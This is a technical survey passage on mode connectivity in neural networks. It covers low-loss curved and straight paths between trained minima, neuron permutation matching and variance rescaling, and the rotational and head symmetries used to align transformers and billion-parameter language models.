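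A low-dimensional plot can show channels that don't exist as well as hide real ones. In one network with four hidden neurons, a slice of the landscape appeared to show a channel on each side of a line of saddles. When the researchers pushed the network off the line to one side, training followed a real channel. When they pushed it to the other side, training left the plotted plane and settled at a minimum with finite weights.

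The loss is almost constant over long distances along a channel, so a path-finding method could find a nearly flat path between two points on it. Neither point would be a minimum, so the path would not show that two minima had merged. Curvature can also mislead, because the channels were flatter than ordinary minima in their flattest direction but steeper in their steepest, and they became steeper during training.

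Channels cannot explain the flat strings of April, because every output weight in that model is fixed at 1. Each ReLU unit adds a nonnegative amount to the output, so no unit can cancel another. If any weight vector grew without limit, the output and the loss would grow with it. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of the student with adjustable output weights. Its units can cancel each other, so a run that seems to stop at a positive loss could still be moving along a channel. The size of its output weights would be worth checking.

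## Straight-line connections and the matching of neurons

The methods in earlier sections search over curved paths for one with low loss. The two endpoints fully determine a straight path, because its points are the weighted averages (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂. High loss on the line is therefore a property of the two networks, not the result of a failed search. Low loss on the line is a stronger property than low loss on some curve, because it means that averaging the two sets of weights in any proportion gives a network that still works. A single low-loss line does not imply that the surrounding region is convex, which would require low loss on the line between every pair of points in the region.

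Measuring the barrier along a line only requires evaluating the network at points on it. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced points. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, found that the midpoint gave the same barrier as the whole line to within 10⁻⁴, and then reported only the midpoint. The midpoint could miss the peak of a lopsided profile. Many of the barriers below are rises in classification error rather than in loss.

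*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two known ways to obtain linearly connected networks. One is to train copies of the same partly trained network, and the other is to reorder the neurons of an independently trained network.

### Copies of one network

In 2020 Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the trained copies' weights, and repeated this for many values of k. The line is called flat here if test error rises by less than 2 percentage points along it. With k = 0, the copies share only their random initial weights. In that case the line was flat for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, but for every larger network the error rose to the level of guessing. The table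 shows when the line became flat.

| Network and data | Copies made after | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0 steps | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could have explained the result. To rule this out, the group restarted the learning-rate schedule and trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps, whatever k was. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. Of the two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 became stable later when measured by training error instead of test error, and Inception-v3 did not become stable by training error at any value of k tested.

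Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, extended the test from pairs of copies to the convex hull of many, which contains all their weighted averages. When the copies split late enough, the centre of the hull performed better than the copies. Each hull of P copies had P − 1 dimensions, the most possible for P points, even in a test with 300 LeNets.

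### What low loss can hide

In *Flat oceans* (November 2026), Lanzillotta and Hofmann repeated the copying experiment and also tracked the networks' outputs. They split 16 pairs of fully connected siblings and 15 pairs of convolutional ones from shared parents at various epochs, and trained all of them on MNIST to epoch 500. Each sibling started with its parent's weights and optimiser state. Loss stayed low along the line between most sibling pairs, while independently trained pairs had much larger barriers. A connection counted as low-loss if the loss rose above the chord by no more than ten times the mean endpoint loss. That threshold is loose in relative terms, but the rise it allows can still be tiny in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

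On test images, loss and classification error stayed stable along many of these lines while the outputs changed visibly. The algebra of squared error shows how this can happen. If e is the network's current error and Δ the change in its outputs, the loss changes by

2⟨e, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product averaged over the examples. When the fit is exact, e is zero and the loss changes by the square of the output change, so an output change of 0.01 shows up as a loss of only 0.0001. When e is not zero, the two terms can cancel. For example, a network whose errors on two outputs change from (0.2, 0) to (0, 0.2) has the same loss before and after, although its outputs have moved by 0.28.

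The paper defines a flat ocean as a convex region of weight space where the outputs on a given dataset are constant or nearly constant. Any straight line inside one has nearly constant loss, so shared oceans might explain why siblings connect. Convolutional siblings shared 60% of their invariant directions, along which the outputs barely change, when they split at epoch 50, and about 75% when they split at epoch 250. But the line between two siblings mostly runs in other directions. Projecting it onto the invariant directions of one sibling and then the other kept 33% of its length for fully connected networks and 44% for convolutional ones, or 11% and 20% of its squared length. Shared oceans are therefore at most part of the explanation. The paper calls these experiments preliminary, and they cover only small networks on an easy dataset.

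### The permutation conjecture

Nothing keeps the neurons of two independently trained networks in the same order. Neuron 1 may detect an edge in one network and a patch of colour in the other, and the midpoint of the line between the networks averages the weights of the two. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this mismatch is the only obstacle to a low-loss line in sufficiently wide networks, so that the neurons of most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent could be reordered to leave no barrier on the line between any two of them.

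Before the neurons were reordered, the size of the barrier depended strongly on the network. For a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, training error rose by 0.02 on MNIST and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, it rose by about 0.9 on CIFAR-10, which made the networks at the top of the barrier no better than guessing. As the shallow networks were widened, the barrier grew until they were about wide enough to fit the training data, then shrank. Adding layers raised the barrier sharply.

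The conjecture is hard to test directly because even 16 neurons have about 20 trillion orderings. Entezari's group instead compared independently trained networks with randomly reordered copies of a single network, for which the conjecture holds by construction. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in the two cases were very similar. This is only indirect evidence, since accuracy can fall to chance in both cases for different reasons. The group also searched for good orderings by simulated annealing, a method of random trial and error that accepts fewer bad moves over time. It removed some barriers in shallow networks, but failed for VGG and ResNet even on the reordered copies, where a perfect ordering existed. Its failure on independently trained VGG and ResNet networks is therefore weak evidence against the conjecture.

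The group proved a version of the conjecture for random, untrained networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units. For any given input of standard length, the neurons of one network can be reordered so that the averaged network's output differs from the average of the two networks' outputs by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving this bound requires about 17 million times as many neurons.

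### Three ways to match neurons

A year later, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three better search methods. To illustrate them, suppose the correct output is ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Network A computes it exactly, and network B approximates it with the two neurons in the opposite order.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
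| A2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| B1 | (0.1, 0.9) | −1.1 |
| B2 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.1 |

**Activation matching** runs both networks on the same data and scores each pair of neurons by the sum of the products of their outputs. It then chooses the pairing with the highest total score. Each layer is a separate linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in polynomial time.

**Weight matching** needs no data. It reorders B's neurons to bring B's weights as close as possible to A's, which is the same as maximising the inner product of the two weight lists. With one hidden layer, this is again a linear assignment problem, where the score of a pair is the inner product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights. In deeper networks, the scores in one layer depend on the orderings of its neighbours, and finding the best orderings for all layers together is NP-hard. Ainsworth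 and colleagues therefore fix the order of every layer but one, solve that layer exactly, and move on to another until nothing changes. The search usually takes seconds to a few minutes, but it may not find the best ordering.

**Straight-through matching** directly minimises the loss at the midpoint between A and a reordered B. Permutations are discrete and have no gradient, so the method keeps a freely adjustable copy of B's weights. At each step it finds the reordering of B nearest to that copy, computes the loss at the midpoint, and applies the gradient to the copy as if the copy were the reordered B. Of the methods tested, it gave the best results and took by far the most computation.

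On the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), all three criteria favour swapping B's neurons:

| B's order | Activation score | Weight score | Squared error at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.2 | −2 | 1.010 |
| Swapped | 1.8 | 4 | 0.003 |

Without the swap, the outgoing weights 1 and −1.1 average to −0.05, and −1 and 1.1 average to 0.05, so the midpoint network's output is close to zero.

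In convolutional networks, the methods match channels instead of single neurons. Layers that add their outputs to the same skip connection must all use one ordering, because the sum would otherwise mix different channels. (Attention layers have further symmetries, which the next section covers.)

### Barriers after matching, and the effect of width

All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier between networks of standard width, but the barrier shrank in wider networks and reached zero for large ResNet-20s. This result was the first zero-barrier line between independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, matching cut the loss barrier by 67%.

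Matching did not find flat lines early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that linear connectivity emerges gradually, but they also cite Benzing and colleagues, who found flat lines between networks at initialisation by using a neuron ordering computed at the end of training. Some of the early barriers may therefore arise because neurons that have not yet learned distinct features are hard to match.

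Ainsworth's group also constructed solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect by a straight path of low loss. Ordinary training does not produce these solutions, so they do not contradict the conjecture, but they show that it depends on which solutions training finds as well as on the architecture.

### Variance collapse

The success with ResNets seemed to contradict an earlier result by Singh and Jaggi. They had matched ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a method that could also pair one neuron with a blend of several, but test accuracy still fell by 16 percentage points on the line between the two networks. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) traced the difference to the effect of averaging on the spread of a neuron's values.

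Let X₁ and X₂ be the inputs that two matched neurons receive before their nonlinearity, with equal variance and correlation ρ. In the first layer, the corresponding neuron of the midpoint network receives their average, whose variance is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ((1 + ρ)/2)·Var(X₁).

Perfectly matched neurons have ρ = 1 and lose no variance. The typical correlation after matching was about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. The formula is exact only in the first layer, but if every layer kept 70% of the variance it received, about 3% would remain after ten layers. In the experiments, the variance in the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50 midpoints fell by more than a factor of ten, and a network whose final neurons hardly vary gives nearly the same output for every image.

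The remedy is to rescale and shift each neuron of the interpolated network so that its mean and standard deviation match those interpolated between the two endpoints. At the midpoint with ρ = 0.4, this means scaling a first-layer neuron by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. Deeper layers require new measurements from the interpolated network, for which about 5,000 training examples are enough.

| Network and data | Midpoint accuracy after matching | After rescaling as well |
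|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The second and third rows resolve the contradiction. Ainsworth's group had replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which rescales the neurons for every input and so may stop the losses from compounding. With batch normalisation, the stored averages no longer fit the interpolated network. The ImageNet rows also show that a smaller loss barrier does not guarantee a usable network, since the matched midpoints were still useless before rescaling. After rescaling, their accuracy was 20.1 points below the endpoints at standard width and 12.9 points at double width.

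Whether a rescaled network still lies on the line depends on the architecture. If batch normalisation follows every convolution, rescaling only the convolution outputs is equivalent to recomputing the stored averages, which Garipov and colleagues also did on their curves, and the trained weights stay on the line. For ResNet-50, this alone gave 53.2%, and rescaling the outputs of whole blocks as well added the last few points. Networks without batch normalisation need changes to the weights themselves. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that such corrections go beyond strict linear interpolation.

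### Removing the rescaling symmetry as well

Matching reorders neurons but does not rescale them. In the one-neuron network from the first section, the solutions (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are equivalent, but the loss midway between them is about 600. Entezari's group ignored this scaling symmetry because training tends to balance the weights of successive layers.

Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, removed both the scaling and permutation symmetries before measuring any path. Starting from the first layer, they scaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and rescaled its outgoing weights to compensate. They gave the last layer a fixed overall length, which preserves the predicted class but not the loss. They then matched the two networks' neurons layer by layer according to the angles between their incoming weights, and followed the shortest path that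 keeps every length fixed, which is an arc for each neuron instead of a straight line.

Most of the reduction in the barriers came from matching. Normalising mainly changed the shape of the error profile along the path, which became lower and flatter near the endpoint that was less sensitive to noise in its weights. This supports the decision by Entezari's group to focus on permutations, at least for networks trained in the usual way.

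Barriers were also lower between flatter solutions. But even between the flattest VGG-16 solutions on CIFAR-10, training error reached about 20% on the straight path. When Pittorino and colleagues retrained the midpoint and used it as a bend, the error stayed below 0.1%, whichever kinds of solution the path joined. A path with one bend therefore connected networks that a straight path did not, although constant error is weaker evidence of a connection than constant loss.

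### Narrow networks and later refinements

The persistent barriers between networks of ordinary width are the main evidence against a broad reading of the conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed a good ordering of the neurons, or that narrow networks may differ in ways that no reordering can undo.

The second possibility is real even for networks that compute the same function. Take the teacher–student setting with two perpendicular teacher vectors v₁ and v₂ of length 1, and output weights fixed at 1. A student with two units has only one solution apart from reordering, so matching always removes the barrier between global minima. A student with three units has both of these:

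- (½v₁, ½v₁, v₂), with two units sharing the first teacher unit;
- (v₁, ½v₂, ½v₂), with two units sharing the second.

However the units are ordered, at least one unit copies v₁ in one solution and v₂ in the other. With the best ordering, the loss on the straight line between the solutions peaks at about 0.0057, a sixteenth of the peak for swapping two whole units directly. There is no barrier on a bent path that first merges the two halves of v₁ into one unit and then splits v₂ between its own unit and the one left empty.

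A spare neuron can therefore make a flat curve between two minima possible while also preventing the straight line between them from being flat. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu (2025) studied two-layer ReLU students of this general kind. They found that the barrier left after matching falls, rises and falls again as the student widens, a pattern known as double descent. This fits a conjecture about sufficiently wide networks, but a modest increase in width does not necessarily lower the barrier.

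The exact minima of the linear networks from the first section form two separate pieces. Zhao and colleagues proved that with at least two hidden neurons per layer and invertible weights, reordering neurons can always put two minima in the same piece. The path between them may still be curved.

The original conjecture is that each network has one ordering of its neurons that works with all the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence supported only a weaker claim, that each pair of networks has its own ordering. If one ordering aligns A with B and another aligns B with C, combining them may not align A with C. Entezari's group had earlier searched for orderings by simulated annealing, which lowered some barriers for two networks at a time but made little difference for five, either because of this difficulty or because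 the search was limited. The 2024 paper found that barriers among three networks fall as width increases, the first evidence that the stronger claim may hold under some conditions. It also found that a single ordering aligns two networks throughout their training. Crisostomi developed a merging method that aligns a whole collection of networks to one shared ordering instead of using one of them as the reference.

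If permutations were the only obstacle, an architecture without permutation symmetry should give flat lines with no matching. Researchers can build one by fixing some of each neuron's weights at constants that are the same in every run. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, note that this only sometimes works. They argue that neurons can remain interchangeable on the data even when the architecture distinguishes them. Suppose one neuron receives only the first pixel of an image and another only the second. If the two pixels are always equally bright, either neuron can learn the same feature with a weight of the same size, so different runs may assign it differently. If the second pixel is always a tenth as bright, the second neuron needs a weight ten times as large to learn the feature. Training that favours small weights then tends to assign the feature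 to the first neuron in every run, so the networks' neurons already match.

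## Transformers, language models and generative models

Transformers have several symmetries besides permutation, so two independently trained transformers can stay badly misaligned even when their neurons are in the best possible order.

### Why reordering neurons is not enough

A transformer works on a sequence of positions, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It keeps a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, at each position. Each layer takes a normalised copy of this vector as input, computes an update and adds it to the stream. Feed-forward layers compute the update with ordinary hidden neurons, one position at a time. Attention layers use several units called heads to move information between positions.

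Let x_m be the vector that a head reads at position m, written as a row. The head scores how relevant position n is to position m by

x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds x_n W_V W_O to position m in proportion to the weight of n. Only the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O affect the result. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_V by W_V M changes nothing if W_K and W_O absorb the inverse.

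The residual stream has a symmetry of its own. A common form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This depends only on the vector's length, so for any orthogonal matrix G (a rotation or reflection),

RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G.

Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by G, and every matrix that reads from it by Gᵀ, therefore leaves the output unchanged. This does not work for ordinary hidden neurons, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation mixes the coordinates. Many transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, but moving that subtraction into the neighbouring weights turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm without changing the function the network computes.

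The smallest example has a residual stream of two numbers. Suppose network B is a copy of network A rotated by 180 degrees, so that B writes −x wherever A writes x, and its reading matrices have the opposite sign. Halfway between the two networks, everything written to the stream averages to zero. Swapping B's two coordinates helps only a little, because the average of (x₁, x₂) and (−x₂, −x₁) is ((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2), which retains only the difference between the two numbers. Rotating B back by 180 degrees makes the networks identical.

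The rotations are large in real models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine independently trained copies of a 70-million-parameter language model and found that the rotations between their residual streams were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

### Aligning small transformers

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) sort the symmetries into four classes, each including the ones before it.

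| Class | What it allows | Where a transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering | Feed-forward neurons |
| Semi-permutation | Reordering and splitting | Attention heads, and feed-forward neurons that use ReLU |
| Orthogonal | Rotation and reflection | The residual stream |
| Invertible | Any reversible linear change | Inside each head, between W_Q and W_K and between W_V and W_O |

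A head can be split much as a neuron can, into two heads that have the same attention scores and produce fractions α and 1 − α of the original head's output. The orthogonal class adds the most freedom to the search because the rotations of a residual stream of 256 numbers form a continuous family with 256 × 255/2 = 32,640 free parameters, whereas the numbers can be reordered in only finitely many ways.

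Theus's group extended weight matching, which needs no data, to these classes:

1. Collect the matrices that read from or write to the stream into R_A for one network and R_B for the other. Find the orthogonal matrix O that minimises ‖R_A − R_B O‖. If the singular value decomposition of R_BᵀR_A is UΣVᵀ, the answer is O = UVᵀ.
2. Pair the heads in each layer by the distance between their products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which is a linear assignment problem.
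3. Pair the feed-forward neurons in the same way as in simpler networks.
4. Repeat, because each answer depends on the others. The barrier stopped falling after about five rounds.

The second method, learned matching, starts from this result and trains the transformations. At each step, it picks a point near the middle of the line between A and the transformed B, measures the loss there, and adjusts the transformations to lower it. It then replaces the adjusted transformations with the nearest valid permutations and orthogonal matrices, so B's function never changes.

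The experiments used vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from four random seeds, and two small GPT-2 language models trained on BookCorpus. All had six layers and eight attention heads. Their dimensions imply about 3 million weights for the vision models and 45 million for the language models. The table gives the barrier in test loss above the chord.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
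|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with only permutations of the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of rotations, which removed the remaining barrier for the vision models and about three quarters of it for GPT-2. The barrier of 0.41 is low compared with 4.35, but it still multiplies perplexity by e^0.41, or about 1.5.

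Learned matching depends heavily on its starting point. The barrier vanished within one or two passes through the data when weight matching came first, but a barrier remained after 15 passes without it. The learned stage hardly changed the order of heads and neurons, and it rotated the residual stream mostly by less than 45° in any plane. A rectangular version of the matrix O can also align networks of different widths, but between vision transformers with residual streams of 256 and 512 dimensions, the loss still rose noticeably near the smaller network.

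### Position encoding and larger datasets

How much freedom a head has depends on how the model represents word order. Older transformers add a position vector to the input, which leaves the symmetries as they were. Most current language models use rotary encoding, which inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices, so the score becomes

x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ.

Here R_{m−n} turns each pair of coordinates by an angle proportional to the distance between the two positions. The inverse in W_K now cancels M only if M commutes with these rotations, so M can only rotate and rescale each pair. For a head with 64 coordinates, M then has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, apart from exceptional weight settings, the only symmetries of such an attention layer are these rotations and rescalings by M,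 reorderings of the heads, and invertible changes between W_V and W_O.

Tran and colleagues then tested a data-free matching method based on this result. When they retrained only the first attention layer of small models from different random starts, pairing the heads left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier. Aligning the matrices inside each head as well left only 7% to 11%. Flat lines also appeared when they retrained all the attention layers, but when they retrained whole models, they found flat lines only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or three large text collections, even after trying many head orderings and seeds. They point out that a flat line may still exist in these cases, because nobody can certify that a matching is the best one.

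They also call connectivity after the LayerNorm conversion a variant of linear mode connectivity, because the line joins rewritten networks. A similar qualification may apply to the attention heads in the experiments by Theus and colleagues, who represent each head by two products of its four matrices instead of the matrices themselves. The vision models' heads have 32 coordinates, so each product has rank at most 32, but the average of two such products can have rank 64. If the line runs through the products, its interior points need larger heads than the endpoints.

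### Pretrained models with billions of weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, aligned publicly released models instead of training their own. Their method transforms the matrices inside each head directly and learns the rotation and overall scale of the residual stream. It keeps the order of heads and neurons found by weight matching. At each step, it picks a random point on the line between the two models and adjusts both models' transformations to lower the loss there.

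In principle, transforming both endpoints is equivalent to transforming only B, because applying the same symmetry to the whole line doesn't change the loss along it. But transforming both makes the search easier. For a medium-sized vision transformer, the barrier was 1.05 when the method transformed one endpoint and 0.82 when it transformed both. The one-endpoint search therefore failed to find the lowest possible barrier, and the two-endpoint search may have too.

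In most pairs, the two models also differed in their training data. Each Pythia pair had one language model trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and one trained on the same collection without duplicates. One of the two large vision transformers had extra pretraining on a bigger set of images. The 1.8-billion-parameter models were trained on entirely different text collections. Li and Shen measured the barrier above the mean of the endpoint losses, using ImageNet for vision and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) for language.

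| Model pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Endpoints | Worst point after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 0.66 | 85.8% and 83.0% accuracy | 69.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | Perplexity 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | Perplexity 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | Perplexity 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | Perplexity 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
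| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | Perplexity 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

The reduction is large for every pair, and the Pythia barriers do not grow with model size. But Li and Shen describe the Pythia-160M result as "near-zero", which is generous for a barrier that raises perplexity by about 20%. OLMo-7B remains far from connected. Li and Shen suggest that differences in training data, initialisation or optimisation may explain this. They also ran the OLMo search at a lower learning rate than the Pythia-6.9B search, so it may have been weaker.

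The barrier figures also understate the bump in the middle. On the Pythia-6.9B line, perplexity falls from 13.2 at one end to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, climbs to 15.7 at the midpoint, drops to 9.8 and returns to 13.0 at the other end. Measured from the lowest point, the loss rises by 0.48, more than twice the reported barrier. The line had no such dips before alignment. The dips probably arise because the search minimises loss on WikiText. Mixing in a small share of the other network's transformed weights can then work like fine-tuning on that text, while the endpoints cannot improve because their functions are fixed.

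The aligned blend of the two Pythia-1B models had low loss on WikiText but kept little of the original model's ability on other tasks. It answered 37% of a set of elementary science questions correctly, compared with 57% for the original. On a two-choice test of physical common sense, it scored 56%, compared with 71% for the original and 50% for guessing.

At this scale, weight matching alone lowered the barrier only from 6.57 to 6.50 for the medium-sized vision transformer and raised it from 4.99 to 5.65 for Pythia-410M. Tran's group had also relied on data-free matching, so its failures on large datasets do not conflict with Li and Shen's results. Ignoring the symmetries inside the heads raised the barrier from 0.82 to 1.48 for the vision transformer and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. For Pythia, whose rotary encoding leaves little freedom between queries and keys, the whole increase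 came from the value and output matrices.

### Curved paths between language models

Bending the path removes most of the loss barrier that remains after alignment. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights on five text collections, using five random seeds. They combined learned matching with a path of two straight segments and trained the point where the segments meet, as Garipov's group had done for image classifiers. The table gives the range of average barriers across the five collections for AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, and Muon, a newer one.

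| Optimiser | Straight line after alignment | One bend after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

A barrier of 0.05 raises perplexity by about 5%, so the remaining barriers on the straight lines are weak evidence that the models lie in separate regions.

The group also joined a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, each with about 50 million weights. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and rose to at most 3.55 at the points shown between them. The two optimisers produce visibly different weight matrices, as measured, for example, by their stable rank (the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them). The stable rank rose steadily from 61 to 140 along the path, so the path passes through kinds of network that neither optimiser usually finds.

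Low-loss paths between minima do not always exist. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset for which AdamW and Muon favour solutions in separate pieces of the zero-loss set of a ReLU network with two hidden neurons. When the loss is half the squared error, every path between these solutions reaches a loss of at least ½.

The GPT-2 curves end at an aligned copy of the second model, not at the original. The rotation used in the alignment usually doesn't matter, because a network can be rotated gradually at constant loss, although a reflection cannot be reached this way. Reordering the neurons at constant loss requires an idle neuron, which these models may not have, so strictly the experiments connect one model to a reordered version of the other.

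The evidence for unaligned transformers comes from smaller tasks. The layer-by-layer method of Tian's group, described earlier, joined compact convolutional transformers on CIFAR-10 without alignment. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied the same method to small models trained to add numbers modulo 97. Loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% along the path, and ten repetitions gave similar results. The paper conjectures that all weight settings with loss below that level form one connected region, but its experiments, like those behind the similar claim by Tian's group, sample only solutions that training reaches.

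### Generative and contrastive models

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (August 2026) applied the layer-by-layer method to two models that do not classify images. The first, trained on photographs of flowers (Flowers102), is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones from pure noise. The second, NanoCLIP, was trained on captioned photographs (Flickr30k). It has one encoder for images and one for captions, and its contrastive loss is lower when the encoders place matching pairs close together. The experimenters trained each model from two random seeds and looked for a path between the two trained networks without first aligning them.

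The experimenters changed the order in which layers start to move. The diffusion model shrinks an image through a series of blocks, then enlarges it, with direct connections between blocks of the same resolution. Its layers joined the search in groups from the outermost resolution inwards, so that connected blocks started moving at about the same time. For NanoCLIP, the order alternated between two image blocks and one text layer. The experimenters also replaced plain stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

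| Model and method | Highest training loss | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, new method | 0.03 | Test loss up to 0.15 |
| Diffusion, AutoNEB | 0.17 | Test loss up to 0.18 |
| NanoCLIP, new method | 0.09 | Training accuracy at least 95% |
| NanoCLIP, AutoNEB | 6.69 | Training accuracy down to 5% |

The new method joined the same endpoints at much lower training loss, so the high peaks on AutoNEB's paths were not real barriers. The new searches took 59 hours for the diffusion model and 77 for NanoCLIP on one graphics processor. AutoNEB, using 11 images between the endpoints, ran for 23 and 41 hours on a different type of processor.

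For NanoCLIP, the experimenters checked 20 points between each pair of neighbouring steps on the path, which raised the highest training loss they found by less than 5.3%. The diffusion path stopped slightly short of its target. A straight line across the remaining gap reached a training loss of 0.038, compared with a maximum of 0.034 on the path itself.

The diffusion result connects the minima in training loss only. Test loss ended near 0.04, so its peak of 0.15 is a substantial rise. Image quality also worsened along the path. The experimenters generated 1,000 images at each of 41 points and compared them with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure on which lower is better. The distance was generally higher between the endpoints than at the endpoints themselves.

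The choice of optimiser mattered most for NanoCLIP, where plain gradient descent could raise the training loss by a factor of 100. On the diffusion model the differences were small. Moving all layers at once gave an average training loss of 0.031 instead of 0.025 over the part of the path tested. Each model was tested with only one pair of endpoints, so the results show that low-loss paths can exist for loss functions like these, but not how often they do.

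### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network learns to satisfy an equation instead of fitting labelled examples. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested two problems, a one-dimensional equation and the two-dimensional deformation of a rubber-like solid. For the first, they trained small networks with tanh neurons to solve

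u″(x) + f(x) = 0, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

The function f was chosen so that the exact solution was u(x) = −2x sin(2πx). The loss is either the average squared error in the equation or the Deep Ritz loss, an energy that the exact solution minimises.

For each loss, they trained two networks from different random starts and joined them with a quadratic Bézier curve, without aligning the networks. They chose the curve's control point to minimise the squared difference between the loss on the curve and the loss at its first endpoint. This penalises high peaks more heavily than minimising the average loss does. Under both losses, the straight line between the networks crossed a high barrier, while the loss along the curve was flat in their plots.

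Spare neurons are a plausible explanation. In a network with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard found that the neurons' outputs had a rank of 11 under the energy loss and 13 under the squared error. The remaining outputs were effectively combinations of others, so the output weights could change without altering the solution. Starting from a trained network, they then took 500 steps in the flattest available direction. The weights moved 20 units, 2.5 times the length of the original weight vector, while the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹.

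### Comparison by architecture

The barriers in the table come from different losses and datasets, so their sizes are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Architecture | Curved path | Straight line, unaligned | Straight line, aligned | Largest scale tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image classifiers | Yes, with low or negligible barriers | Error rises to guessing | Flat for wide ResNet-20; barrier remains for ResNet-50 | Curves: CIFAR-100 and ten ImageNet classes; lines: full ImageNet | The groups of Draxler, Garipov, Tian, Ainsworth and Jordan |
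| Small vision transformers | Yes, unaligned (training loss below 0.1) | 1.69 to 2.46 | 0.00 | CIFAR-100, about 3 million weights for the lines | Tian's group (curve); Theus and colleagues (lines) |
| Large vision transformers | No test found | 6.47 | 0.66 | ImageNet, ViT-Large | Li and Shen |
| Small GPT-2 models | Yes, after alignment (0.01 to 0.06) | 4.35 | 0.18 to 0.45 | 30 to 50 million weights | Zhang and colleagues; Theus and colleagues |
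| Language models with 1 to 7 billion weights | No test found | 3.74 to 8.10 | 0.18 to 1.53 | OLMo-7B | Li and Shen |
| Diffusion model | Yes, in training loss only | No test found | No test found | Flowers102, one pair | *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* |
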